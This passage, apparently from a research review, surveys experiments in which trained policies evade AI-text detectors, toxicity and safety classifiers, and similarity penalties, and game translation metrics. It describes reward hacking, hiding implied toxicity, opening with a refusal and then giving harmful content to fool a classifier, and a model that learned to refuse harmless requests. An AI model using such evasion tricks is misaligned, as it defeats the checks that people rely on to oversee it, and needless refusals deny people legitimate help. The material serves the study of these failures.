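DEPO uses $F$, which padding can lower. If a paraphrase of "The mayor took money from the builder" changes "money" to "cash", and those two words have a similarity of 0.8 while the other six match perfectly, then precision, recall and $F$ are all 6.8/7, or 0.97. Adding seven words about parking whose best matches average 0.4 lowers precision to 0.69 and $F$ to 0.80, if the other vectors don't shift. Recall stays at 0.97 because every word of the original sentence still has its match. A penalty for resembling banned text could therefore use recall to make padding less effective.

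To enforce the requirement, Wang and colleagues used an adjustable multiplier, $\lambda$. They standardised the evasion reward and the BERTScore separately within each group of rewrites, which gives two advantages for each rewrite, and combined them:

$$A = A_{\text{evasion}} + \lambda\, A_{\text{BERTScore}}$$

After each update they changed $\lambda$ according to the current average BERTScore, $\mu$:

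$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda - 0.1\,(\mu - 0.85)\big)$$

If the average similarity is 0.80, $\lambda$ rises by 0.005 and similarity matters slightly more in the next update. If the average is 0.87, $\lambda$ falls by 0.002. The policy tends to settle near 0.85 because $\lambda$ keeps rising while the average is below that value and falls once it is above. Standardising both rewards also avoids a problem in StealthRL, where cosine similarity varied far less than the detector reward.

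The policy trained against the MAGE detector and rewrote 1,600 texts. The evasion rates below use the detector's ordinary probability threshold of 0.5. The ratings come from a language model that judged 300 rewrites from each method.

| Method | Average BERTScore | Evasion rate | Rated equivalence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paraphrase, no training | 0.854 | 3.0% | 4.96 |
| Detector reward only | 0.798 | 89.5% | 4.89 |
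| Fixed weight of 0.3 on BERTScore | 0.834 | 76.8% | 4.93 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 on BERTScore | 0.837 | 34.7% | 4.90 |
| DEPO | 0.857 | 72.5% | 4.94 |
| BERTScore reward only | 0.993 | 0.8% | 4.99 |

DEPO's rewrites were about as similar to their sources as direct paraphrases were, by both BERTScore and the judge's rating, but they evaded the detector 24 times as often. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a policy can learn which faithful wordings a scorer rates low. An entailment score would make it stronger, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

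Rewrites from the policy trained on the detector alone failed the similarity requirement but still averaged 4.89 from the judge, so much of the drop in BERTScore may reflect changed wording rather than changed meaning. The judge penalised changes in appearance only lightly, giving 4.62 to text with so many altered characters that its BERTScore was 0.34. It did penalise serious loss of meaning, giving StealthRL 2.94 when Wang and colleagues tested that method on the same texts.

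Rewrites of a news story about a rower who came 20th at the Olympics, and whom a celebrity mistakenly congratulated on winning gold, show the two kinds of result. The detector-only policy kept these facts but scattered commas and dashes through the text, ending with the statement that she had "finished 20th, not won, gold". The detector scored this version as almost certainly human-written. StealthRL's version was just the first sentence of the story. If StealthRL often deleted text like this, that would help explain its low entailment score, because a rewrite can't entail details it leaves out.

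### What an average requirement allows

DEPO's requirement applies to the average BERTScore, so individual rewrites can fall well below 0.85. If one in ten scored 0.60, the others would need to average only 0.88. Wang and colleagues report only averages, not how many rewrites fell below 0.85. This weakness would matter more with banned content, because a policy required to keep its average similarity to the forbidden allegation below some limit could repeat the allegation almost word for word in a few outputs and write harmless text in the rest.

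The level of the requirement also matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained policies with three minimum averages and measured how human the MAGE detector rated their rewrites, from 0 to 1:

| Required average | Achieved average | Detector's estimate that a human wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.811 | 0.867 |
| 0.85 | 0.858 | 0.707 |
| 0.90 | 0.909 | 0.019 |

Evasion disappeared when the required similarity was 0.90. Direct paraphrases average only 0.854, so this requirement rules out much ordinary rewording and pushes the policy towards copying. The strict limits that Morris and colleagues set had a similar effect.

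### Comparing tokens instead of whole sentences

Wang and colleagues chose BERTScore because they expected it to notice small changes of meaning that a sentence embedding misses. To test this, they made 143 pairs of rewrites, one faithful and one with a single change that altered its meaning. They then measured how much each score fell when the altered version replaced the faithful one:

| Kind of change | Pairs | Fall in Sentence-T5 cosine | Fall in BERTScore |
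|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 26 | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Logical condition | 51 | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Logical relation | 51 | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Who did what to whom | 15 | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| All | 143 | 3.9% | 8.9% |

Swapping the names in "Alicia gave Marcus the camera before the concert" lowered the cosine from 1 to 0.997 and BERTScore from 1 to 0.917. The two sentences contain the same words, but a name's token vector changes with its role in the sentence, and BERTScore can reflect that change.

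The percentages exaggerate BERTScore's advantage for DEPO. The two scores have different scales, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and BERTScore falls further even when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The altered camera sentence still scores well above the required 0.85, while ordinary paraphrases of longer texts average 0.854. In all four groups, the average altered sentence would have met the requirement. BERTScore falls more when the meaning is reversed, but a threshold low enough to permit paraphrase still permits most of these reversals.

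### When evasion carries over to other detectors

Some of these policies evaded only the detector they were trained against, or similar ones. Nicks and colleagues trained one policy against a simple test of how probable its words were. That test's AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.32, but the RoBERTa classifier's rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. A policy trained against that classifier also lowered the AUC of a smaller RoBERTa model from 0.78 to 0.55, but DetectGPT's stayed at 0.81. Among the open-source detectors, policies trained against those that were harder to evade mostly transferred better, although DetectGPT was an exception.

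Transfer was just as uneven for David and Gervais. Their policy trained against Originality.ai evaded six detectors 95% of the time on average. Their policy trained against OpenAI's detector evaded that detector 96% of the time, but it evaded GPTZero only 2% of the time and never evaded Originality.ai. When Tommasel and Rodriguez entered two trained models in a competition judged by unseen detectors, the models came sixth and seventh.

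StealthRL's success against Binoculars may partly come from training against Fast-DetectGPT, which also uses predictable wording as a sign of AI text. The policy's rewrites were far less predictable than the originals, and Binoculars ended with an AUC of 0.055, meaning it nearly always rated a rewrite as more human than real human text. MAGE, a trained classifier, caught more of the rewrites than the other three detectors.

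The choice of training detector also affected what DEPO learned. On texts from another benchmark, RAID, the policy trained against the MAGE detector evaded that detector 86% of the time. A second policy, trained on RAID against the RADAR detector, evaded RADAR 95% of the time but the MAGE detector only 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues also tested DEPO against a detector they had trained on peer reviews. DEPO raised the share of machine-written reviews that this detector classified as human from 3% to 41%, but the detector's AUC remained about 0.99. The rewritten reviews still scored higher than nearly all human ones, so a lower threshold would have caught most of them.

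These results support choosing a held-out scorer that works differently from the training one, as the entailment score did for StealthRL.

### Why authorship is easier to hide than content

A detector has to infer who wrote a text from its style, and in principle a policy can remove that evidence completely. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, describe a limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived for any detector. It depends on the total variation distance $d$ between human and machine writing, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of texts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No detector can do better than

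$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

With $d = 0.2$ the AUC can be at most 0.68, and with $d = 0$ no detector can do better than chance. More text from the same writer raises the limit, unless the two kinds of writing are identical.

A machine-written text in a perfectly human style may contain nothing that a detector could use to identify its origin. A content penalty does not have this limit, because a paraphrase of the allegation against the mayor still makes the allegation, and a sufficiently good judge can recognise it in any wording.

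The policies in these experiments found wording that the detectors happened to rate as human, such as the stray commas in the story about the rower, without writing in a perfectly human style. Such changes can defeat a detector while hardly affecting an embedding. If the source texts of David and Gervais had been banned, an E5 similarity penalty with a threshold of 0.85 would have applied to all the rewrites, since even the least similar ones scored above 0.87. StealthRL's rewrites would also have averaged above that threshold, even though many of them seem to have lost the original meaning.

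None of these policies were rewarded for lowering the cosine, so a policy trained under a similarity penalty might move it further. Its search would probably be harder than the search for text that evades a detector, though. Direct paraphrasing rarely evaded the MAGE detector, but DEPO could find many paraphrases of similar quality that did, because small changes in style can move a detector's estimate from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Embedding scores for faithful paraphrases usually vary much less unless the paraphrase shares few words with the original, so a policy would have to replace much of the vocabulary and still do its task.

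## Training against toxicity and other content classifiers

A policy penalised by a toxicity classifier can lower the score by writing less harmful text, as intended, or by implying something harmful instead of stating it. Some researchers train policies to evade content classifiers, usually to find weaknesses and fix them. Others penalise toxic text to reduce it, so evasion would be an unwanted side effect.

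### Policies trained to evade a classifier

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, trained a policy to write replies that are toxic by implication, using devices such as sarcasm, euphemism and rhetorical questions. They first had GPT-3.5-turbo write replies of this kind and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled the model's own replies as implicitly toxic, explicitly toxic or harmless, and Wen and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model that preferred the implicitly toxic ones. Finally, they ran PPO with a KL penalty and the reward

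$$R(y) = g(y) - \alpha\, c(y)$$

This is the classifier penalty described earlier, with the reward model's score $g(y)$ as the task reward and $\alpha$ as the weight of the penalty. The classifier behind $c(y)$ was trained on BAD, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

Three people labelled each test reply. The table gives the percentage of replies labelled toxic by people that each classifier passed as harmless:

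| Classifier | Role | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | In the reward | 64.3% | 90.2% |
| ToxiGen | Held out | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Davinci003, a prompted language model | Held out | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Held out | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| Perspective API | Held out | 97.0% | 99.6% |

The share of replies that people labelled toxic also rose slightly, from 54% to 59%. PPO therefore made the toxic replies harder to detect without making them rarer. But the classifiers already missed most of them before PPO, and they missed similar shares of the toxic replies that GPT-3.5-turbo produced with only a prompt. The BAD classifier had missed only 25% of the toxic replies in its own dataset. PPO raised the miss rate most for the classifier used in the reward and much less for Davinci003, which works differently.

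Wen and colleagues trained a new classifier on the BAD data and 4,000 human-labelled toxic replies, half from GPT-3.5-turbo and half from the trained policy. It caught 79% of the policy's toxic replies, compared with 10% for the original BAD classifier. A version trained without the policy's replies still caught 72%, so most of the gain came from examples that needed no reinforcement learning. These figures don't measure false alarms, and the policy that produced the replies had never been trained against the new classifier.

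Other attacks start from a fixed text, as the AI-text detector experiments did. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrasing model against sentiment classifiers. The reward rose as the classifier lost confidence in the correct label, but it was zero unless the paraphrase had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original and was grammatical and about as long. An entailment model also had to give the paraphrase less than a 20% chance of contradicting the original.

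The policy wrote 48 paraphrases of each text, and an attack succeeded if at least one of them passed the checks and changed the classifier's answer. Training raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. On average, 20 of the 48 paraphrases worked for each review and 28 for each news item.

However, many of the successful paraphrases had changed the meaning. Three members of the team, who didn't know which method had produced each text, compared paraphrases of 41 financial news items with the originals. Only 59% of the trained policy's successful paraphrases kept the original sentiment, compared with all of the untrained model's. All of these texts had passed both the cosine and contradiction checks, so a policy can apparently learn to pass both while changing the sentiment that the classifier measures.

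Roth and colleagues also report that during training the policy swapped synonyms, cut sentences short, switched a few words into French, added phone numbers and padded reviews with "and and and". It learned to soften sentences by adding "however" or "nonetheless", so the researchers banned such additions. Even in the final runs, the same phrases often appeared in paraphrases of different texts. This fits the earlier prediction that tricks which work on every prompt spread more easily than rewordings that work on only one.

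In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) trained a policy to paraphrase text, including hate speech and offensive tweets, so that classifiers mislabelled it. Half of the reward depended on misleading the classifier and half on an entailment score averaged over both directions. Five classifiers correctly labelled 63% to 90% of an ordinary paraphraser's rewrites, but only 35% to 42% of the trained policy's. Retraining the classifiers on the policy's paraphrases raised that share by 3 to 13 percentage points. Human readers judged that 72% of 36 successful film-review paraphrases kept the original sentiment, but Kassem and Saad didn't run this check on hate speech.

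Kassem and Saad's paraphrases had an average entailment score of about 0.90, but their average cosine similarity to the source was only 0.71 to 0.74 with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. If the sources had been banned texts, a similarity threshold of 0.8 would have missed the average paraphrase. Training against the classifier probably explains little of the low similarity, because the ordinary paraphraser's averages were mostly 0.77 to 0.78. They also discarded rewrites with low entailment scores before measuring.

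### Why a successful attack doesn't predict ordinary training

An attack shows that some texts keep the unwanted content and still pass the classifier, and that training can find them when the reward favors both. Wen and colleagues' reward favored both, since $g(y)$ rewarded the policy for staying toxic. Red-teaming attackers with novelty rewards also earn reward for causing harm. A developer who wants less toxic text normally doesn't reward toxicity or harm.

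Wen and colleagues ran a version without $g(y)$, leaving only the classifier penalty and the KL penalty. The table splits the replies that people labelled toxic into those that classifiers missed and those they caught, calculated from average miss rates across the five classifiers:

| Training | Toxic replies | Toxic and missed | Toxic and caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 54.0% | 41.4% | 12.6% |
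| Full reward | 58.8% | 50.9% | 7.9% |
| Classifier penalty only | 20.9% | 18.0% | 2.9% |

With the penalty alone, the toxicity that classifiers caught fell by about 77%, and the toxicity they missed by about 57%. The remaining toxicity was therefore harder to detect, but there was much less of it. The policy mostly changed the content of its replies, even though it started from a model prepared to imply toxic things, probably because a harmless reply scored at least as well as a veiled insult.

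The result is less reassuring for a task that needs the banned content. In the council example, reporting the allegation improves the summary, so the task reward acts as $g(y)$. A reward for preserving meaning can have the same effect. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a policy to rewrite toxic text and rewards it for both lowering toxicity and keeping the meaning. A rewrite that implies the insult can score well on both if the classifier misses implied toxicity. The paper reports that its method handles implicit toxicity poorly, mainly for lack of training examples, and that even human annotators can find it hard to recognise.

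### Early experiments that aimed for less toxic text

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) present Reinforce-Detoxify, an early method that uses PPO to train the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue sentences, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They measured the results with a different scorer, Google's Perspective API. The chance that at least one of 20 continuations scored 0.5 or higher fell from 0.70 to 0.04 for toxic prompts and from 0.23 to 0.005 for other prompts.

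The published samples suggest that the policy changed the subject. For example, the original model continued the prompt "After talking with her, I am sure she is full" with a sexual remark, while the trained model wrote about her enthusiasm and a possible role in growing a company. When trained without the KL penalty, the policy repeated fragments of words instead.

Perspective is a weak test for evasion, though. It missed about 97% of the implied toxicity in Wen and colleagues' experiment, even before PPO. It also comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that published the comments used to train Faal and colleagues' classifier, so the two scorers may make the same errors. Faal and colleagues didn't have people rate the outputs.

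In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic without reinforcement learning: filtering toxic documents out of its training data, choosing the least toxic of up to four outputs, and steering its internal activations while it wrote. They also tested combinations of these methods. Human toxicity ratings fell roughly in line with scores from the Perspective classifier, so the lower scores did reflect less toxic text. However, choosing among four outputs is much less likely to find a classifier's errors than thousands of training updates are.

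The errors that Welbl and colleagues did find were harmless texts scored as toxic. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the most heavily filtered training data, 30% of continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The filtered models also became worse at predicting text about or by some minority groups. They lost more accuracy on text about female actors than male actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, they lost the most accuracy on text about Hispanic Americans.

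A policy trained against such a classifier could learn to avoid these subjects, since even a friendly sentence about them might lower its reward. Faal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also training their classifier to recognise which groups a comment mentions. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.45 to 0.02 for prompts about African Americans and from 0.37 to 0.03 for prompts about Asian Americans. Perplexity barely changed for most groups, but it rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion. These measurements don't show whether the policy still wrote about the groups or changed the subject.

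### Recent training against safety classifiers

Two experiments that used preference training instead of reinforcement learning found little sign of evasion. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) measured the toxicity of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with a classifier built to detect implied toxicity. Preference training lowered the probability of toxic output from 0.56 to 0.41, so implied toxicity fell too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a model using either a text classifier or probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The toxicity rate fell from 0.23 to 0.11 with the text classifier and to 0.14–0.15 with probes. After training, the same probes still detected toxicity almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.977, so the model had not learned to hide it from them.

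*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for evasion. The study used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B against Jev, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. For harmful requests, the reward was 1 minus this probability. For other requests, the reward was higher when the policy did not refuse. Two held-out judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses, but their scores never affected the reward.

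Lee and colleagues counted a confident miss when a held-out judge labeled a response harmful but Jev gave it at least a 93% probability of being harmless. If $H$ is the share of responses that are harmful and $m$ is the share of those that Jev confidently misses, the amount of missed harm is $H \times m$, which can fall even while $m$ rises if $H$ falls enough. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 for Llama, using Qwen3Guard's labels. The yes/no reward was 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

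| Reward | Harmful responses ($H$) | Share missed ($m$) | Missed harm ($H \times m$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 13% → 32% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10% → 30% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

With the probability reward, undetected harm fell in all 11 runs across both models, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. As in Wen and colleagues' run with only the classifier penalty, training reduced both detectable and undetected harm, but detectable harm fell faster.

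Refusing was the usual way to earn the reward. In the two runs that Lee and colleagues checked by hand, about 95% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard passed were refusals. Qwen2.5 also began to refuse many harmless requests that looked risky, and its refusal rate on one test rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. Answering harmful requests earned no reward, so the model lost nothing by refusing them. A policy that has to summarise a council meeting can't earn its reward by refusing.

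Missed harm rose in both runs with the yes/no reward, although the classifier was the same. The success rate of harmful requests in a standard test still fell from 29% to about 16%, so that test alone would have made the training look like an improvement. A yes/no reward is a thresholded penalty, and the result fits the theoretical expectation that thresholds encourage evasion. The yes/no reward also weakened the training signal, because all eight responses got the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward. These are only two runs on one model, and the rise measured with Qwen3Guard was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts.

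The clearest sign of evasion came when Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with the open classifier WildGuard and kept the probability reward. According to gpt-oss, missed harm rose in both runs, significantly in one, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful requests. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, so the policy had kept the harmful content and changed how the response began. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Nobody checked them by hand, but both runs also ended with higher scores than the original model on a separate benchmark of harmful answers.

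Human readers disagreed with the held-out judges about Jev's misses. Of 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, the final human label was harmful for only 13%. At least one of the two annotators saw harm in 33%, and the two agreed only slightly better than chance. The table's figures for missed harm are therefore probably too high. All 60 responses came from the end of training, so they don't show whether harm that people would recognise among the misses rose or fell during training.

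Held-out judges can also miss harm that the training classifier misses. In a test before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Another classifier, Llama-Guard-3, missed 15 of those 30. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would have missed about three. The human check after training found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one. A held-out judge therefore gives weaker evidence than its separate training suggests, and two judges may agree because they miss the same harm.

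### How classifiers and encoders differ

A content classifier learns one general boundary between safe and unsafe text, so it can recognise a new insult that resembles nothing on a list of banned texts. But if the policy finds a feature that the classifier associates with safe text, such as an opening refusal, that feature may fool the classifier on every request. Padding may likewise lower a similarity penalty on every request.

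Toxicity classifiers and encoders also produce different false alarms. A toxicity classifier may penalise harmless text about a minority group because similar words often appear in abuse, while an encoder's false alarms come from wording shared with a banned text, as with the denial of the allegation against the mayor.

Toxicity classifiers and embedding-similarity penalties both have trouble with implied meaning, because readers have to infer it from what may be ordinary words. Wen and colleagues examined toxic replies that all five of their classifiers had missed and found that recognising them took background knowledge and reasoning. When they added their own written analysis to Davinci003's prompt, it detected the toxicity. An encoder that embeds each text separately can't use an explanation in this way.

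A designer can repair a classifier by training it on labelled examples of what it missed, which worked well for Wen and colleagues but much less well for Kassem and Saad. To repair a similarity penalty, the designer can add the evasive paraphrase to the list of banned texts, without retraining anything. The penalty then covers that paraphrase and close variants, but a new wording that shares little vocabulary with the banned texts could still score low.

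## Training towards a similarity score

A similarity score can also serve as a reward. For example, a translation system can be rewarded more when a scorer rates its output closer to a human translation. The system is then also rewarded for texts that score higher than they should. The search for semantic collisions had already found such texts by following the scorer's gradients. Translation experiments show that ordinary training, which uses only the scores, can find them too.

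### One translation for every sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, first trained small translation models in the usual way, to predict human translations word by word. They then fine-tuned each model on one automatic metric, using minimum risk training. For a source sentence $x$ with human translation $y$, the model lists 12 candidate translations that it considers likely. The metric compares each candidate $\hat{y}$ with $y$, which gives a loss $\Delta(\hat{y}, y)$ that is low when the score is high. Training reduces the expected loss

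$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{\hat{y}\in\mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ for the candidates. The model lowers this sum by moving probability towards candidates that the metric prefers. The effect is much like GRPO without a KL penalty.

One of the metrics, BLEURT, is a BERT network that takes a translation together with a human translation of the same sentence and predicts how people would rate the first. After training on BLEURT, the English-to-German model gave the same German passage for 689 of 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differed by one capital letter for another 386. The passage praises a hotel's location and helpful staff. BLEURT rated it 0.87 when the human translation was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

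The table shows how much scores changed when the English-to-German model was trained on each metric. COMET is another learned metric, and BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Metric used in training | Change in that metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
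| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

The collapse depended on the language as well as the metric. Training on BLEURT also ruined translation into Chinese and halved BLEU for translation into Finnish, but it did little harm in the three directions into English. Training on BARTScore ruined five of the six directions, and one of the resulting models output "Mallorca!" over and over for many German sentences. Training on BERTScore ruined none, perhaps because a stock passage has few tokens that match the reference well. But BERTScore also rose by less than 1% in every direction, so these runs hardly tested it.

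Yan and colleagues trace the hotel passage to the training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce such sentences before BLEURT rewarded them. The passage also scored highly on every input, and according to the theory, tricks of this kind should spread fastest.

One remedy mixed the metric with the ordinary loss for predicting the words of the human translation:

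$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{metric}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores on the learned metrics rose and scores on the word-based ones held steady. The other remedy combined BLEURT with a second metric. With BLEURT alone, the entropy of the model's test outputs was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. Adding BERTScore or COMET raised it to 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically every output was different.

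Yan and colleagues had no human ratings, and they acknowledge that their method can't reveal a fault that all the metrics share. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects failures of MetricX, a newer learned metric, and reports that they lead to reward hacking in multilingual translation. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) includes a mixed reward that adds BLEU to a learned metric, similar to the second remedy.

### An embedding reward that stayed useful

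BLEURT isn't a cosine between two separate embeddings, so the Tibetan experiments of Zhang and colleagues are closer to a similarity penalty. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 examples, so that it wrote usable text, and then trained it with GRPO on the rest of the data. With $s$ as the cosine similarity between output and reference, the reward was

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le \tau \\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & s > \tau \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R = 1.5\,R_{\text{sim}} + R_{\text{lang}}$$

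$R_{\text{lang}}$ is 1 if the output is in one language and 0 if it mixes languages. The minimum $\tau$ is roughly the similarity the model had reached before GRPO. Zhang and colleagues don't state its value, but the model's average similarity on translation at that point was 0.56. If $\tau$ were 0.56, an output with a cosine of 0.72 would score 0.36 for similarity and 1.55 in total, while a vague sentence with a cosine of 0.5 would score only the 1 for language.

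The rescaling probably matters less than the minimum. Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, rescaling the similarity reward changes only its weight relative to the language reward.

The table compares the result with two baselines, the model before GRPO and a model fine-tuned on the reference texts of the whole dataset. The word-overlap scores are BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L for headlines.

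| Task | Model | Word overlap | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Before GRPO | 0.395 | 0.559 |
| Translation | Embedding reward | 0.452 | 0.716 |
| Translation | Fine-tuned on all references | 0.601 | 0.828 |
| Headlines | Before GRPO | 0.220 | 0.577 |
| Headlines | Embedding reward | 0.253 | 0.640 |
| Headlines | Fine-tuned on all references | 0.310 | 0.650 |

Word overlap rose even though the reward didn't include it, so the policy was not just exploiting the encoder. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, preferred the fully fine-tuned model for translations (59% to 34%) and the reward-trained model for headlines (51% to 35%). The reward-trained translation model also kept more of its Chinese ability, scoring 47.0 against 41.8 on a reading test.

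Fine-tuning on references reached a higher similarity than training on similarity itself, so the policy was still far from the highest score available. If the encoder has a universal text, the policy would probably need more training to reach it. GRPO made a single pass through the data with a very low learning rate. The encoder may have helped too, since its training on Tibetan–Chinese pairs taught it to separate true translations from other sentences. But Zhang and colleagues tested neither a longer run nor a reward without the minimum, so it isn't clear which of these kept the reward useful.

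They did test the language check. Training with a reward of BLEU plus embedding similarity gave a final similarity of 0.62 with the check and 0.23 without it. They report that the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese without the check, and they describe this as reward hacking. The score of 0.23 doesn't fit that description well, because mixed text that fooled the encoder should have had a high similarity, and 0.23 is far below where the model started.

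### Matching by quantity

Other recent rewards for similarity failed because writing more raised the chance of a match. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human critiques. At first the reward measured recall, the share of human points that the model covered, and the model wrote far too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques, and the similarity reward rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then prompted the scoring model to check for repetition first.

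*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions in a recording and learned to produce long lists of them, because synonyms were not penalized and each extra word was another chance to match the reference. The paper counters this with a length penalty, in three versions. When the model lists nine words and the reference has three, the versions give factors of 0.14, 0.33 and 0.50.

### Fluent sentences with changed meanings

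In research on language drift, the reward depends only on whether a second model can use the text. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) had one model translate French photo captions into English and another translate that English into German, and trained both on the quality of the German. The German's BLEU score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English's fell from 27.2 to 12.4. In one run the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of 35 captions about a child, and the second model learned to translate "punk" as the German for "child".

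Much of this English was also broken. A reward for fluency brought its BLEU score back up to 21.6, but the sentences still lost content, such as the colour of a man's jacket. Adding a reward for matching the photograph raised the score to 23.7, and Lee and colleagues then found no more swaps like "punk". With the photograph reward alone, the score was only 14.2.

Messages can drift in meaning even when they are perfectly fluent. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) trained two models to play a strategy game together. One chose from 500 instructions written by people, and the other carried them out. The pair won more often after training, but an order to build a swordsman now sometimes produced a spearman, a slightly stronger unit. When the second model had to follow instructions from several partners, each playing under different rules, it made fewer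 such substitutions. It also won more often when paired with the original instructor, winning 61% of games compared with 48%.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, went further and restricted a speaker to true, human-written captions of a picture. A listener had to pick that picture out of two. When both models' visual parts trained together, the listener was right 96% of the time and people only 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one because the models had attached some private meaning to the sentence.

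In a version where the speaker wrote its own captions, a KL penalty raised people's success from 62% to 69%, and training against a fixed listener raised it to 75%. Both were below the 78% people achieved with captions from before this training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried a different remedy in the translation game. They copied the current model, trained the copy briefly on the task, had the original imitate the copy's output for a limited number of steps, and repeated the cycle. This raised German BLEU by 12.6 points without lowering the English score, whereas plain training raised German by 11.3 and lowered English by 10.2. Drift returned as soon as they stopped the cycle. Mixing in human translations during training also worked, but weights strong enough to stop the drift lowered German BLEU by up to 3.6 points.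 According to the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a later method combines the cycle with human translations.

These private codes only work if the partner learns them, and a frozen encoder can't learn. A policy that wrote "punk" for "mayor" might lower its output's similarity to the banned allegation, but readers would miss the allegation too. A KL penalty or a fluency reward would still do little to preserve meaning here.

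### Rewarding closeness and difference together

Some paraphrasing systems reward a policy for staying close in meaning to the source while changing the words, which is nearly what a policy must do to evade a similarity penalty. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Oymak and Hristidis, 2020) rewards cosine similarity to the source only within a band. The similarity reward is zero below the lower limit, where the text is probably unrelated, and above the upper limit, where it is probably a copy. The upper limit works as a thresholded similarity penalty. The system also rewards fluency and sharing few words with the source.

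In *Unsupervised Contextual Paraphrase Generation using Lexical Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Garg, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) trained a small GPT-2 model to reword customer-service replies and had people check the meaning of the results. The reward was the average of four scores: BERTScore similarity to the original reply, fit with the conversation, fluency, and difference in wording. Training also included a KL penalty.

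| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore similarity | 0.732 | 0.671 |
| Difference in wording (1 − BLEU) | 0.560 | 0.742 |
| Similarity rated by people (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.74 |
| Difference in wording rated by people (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.83 |

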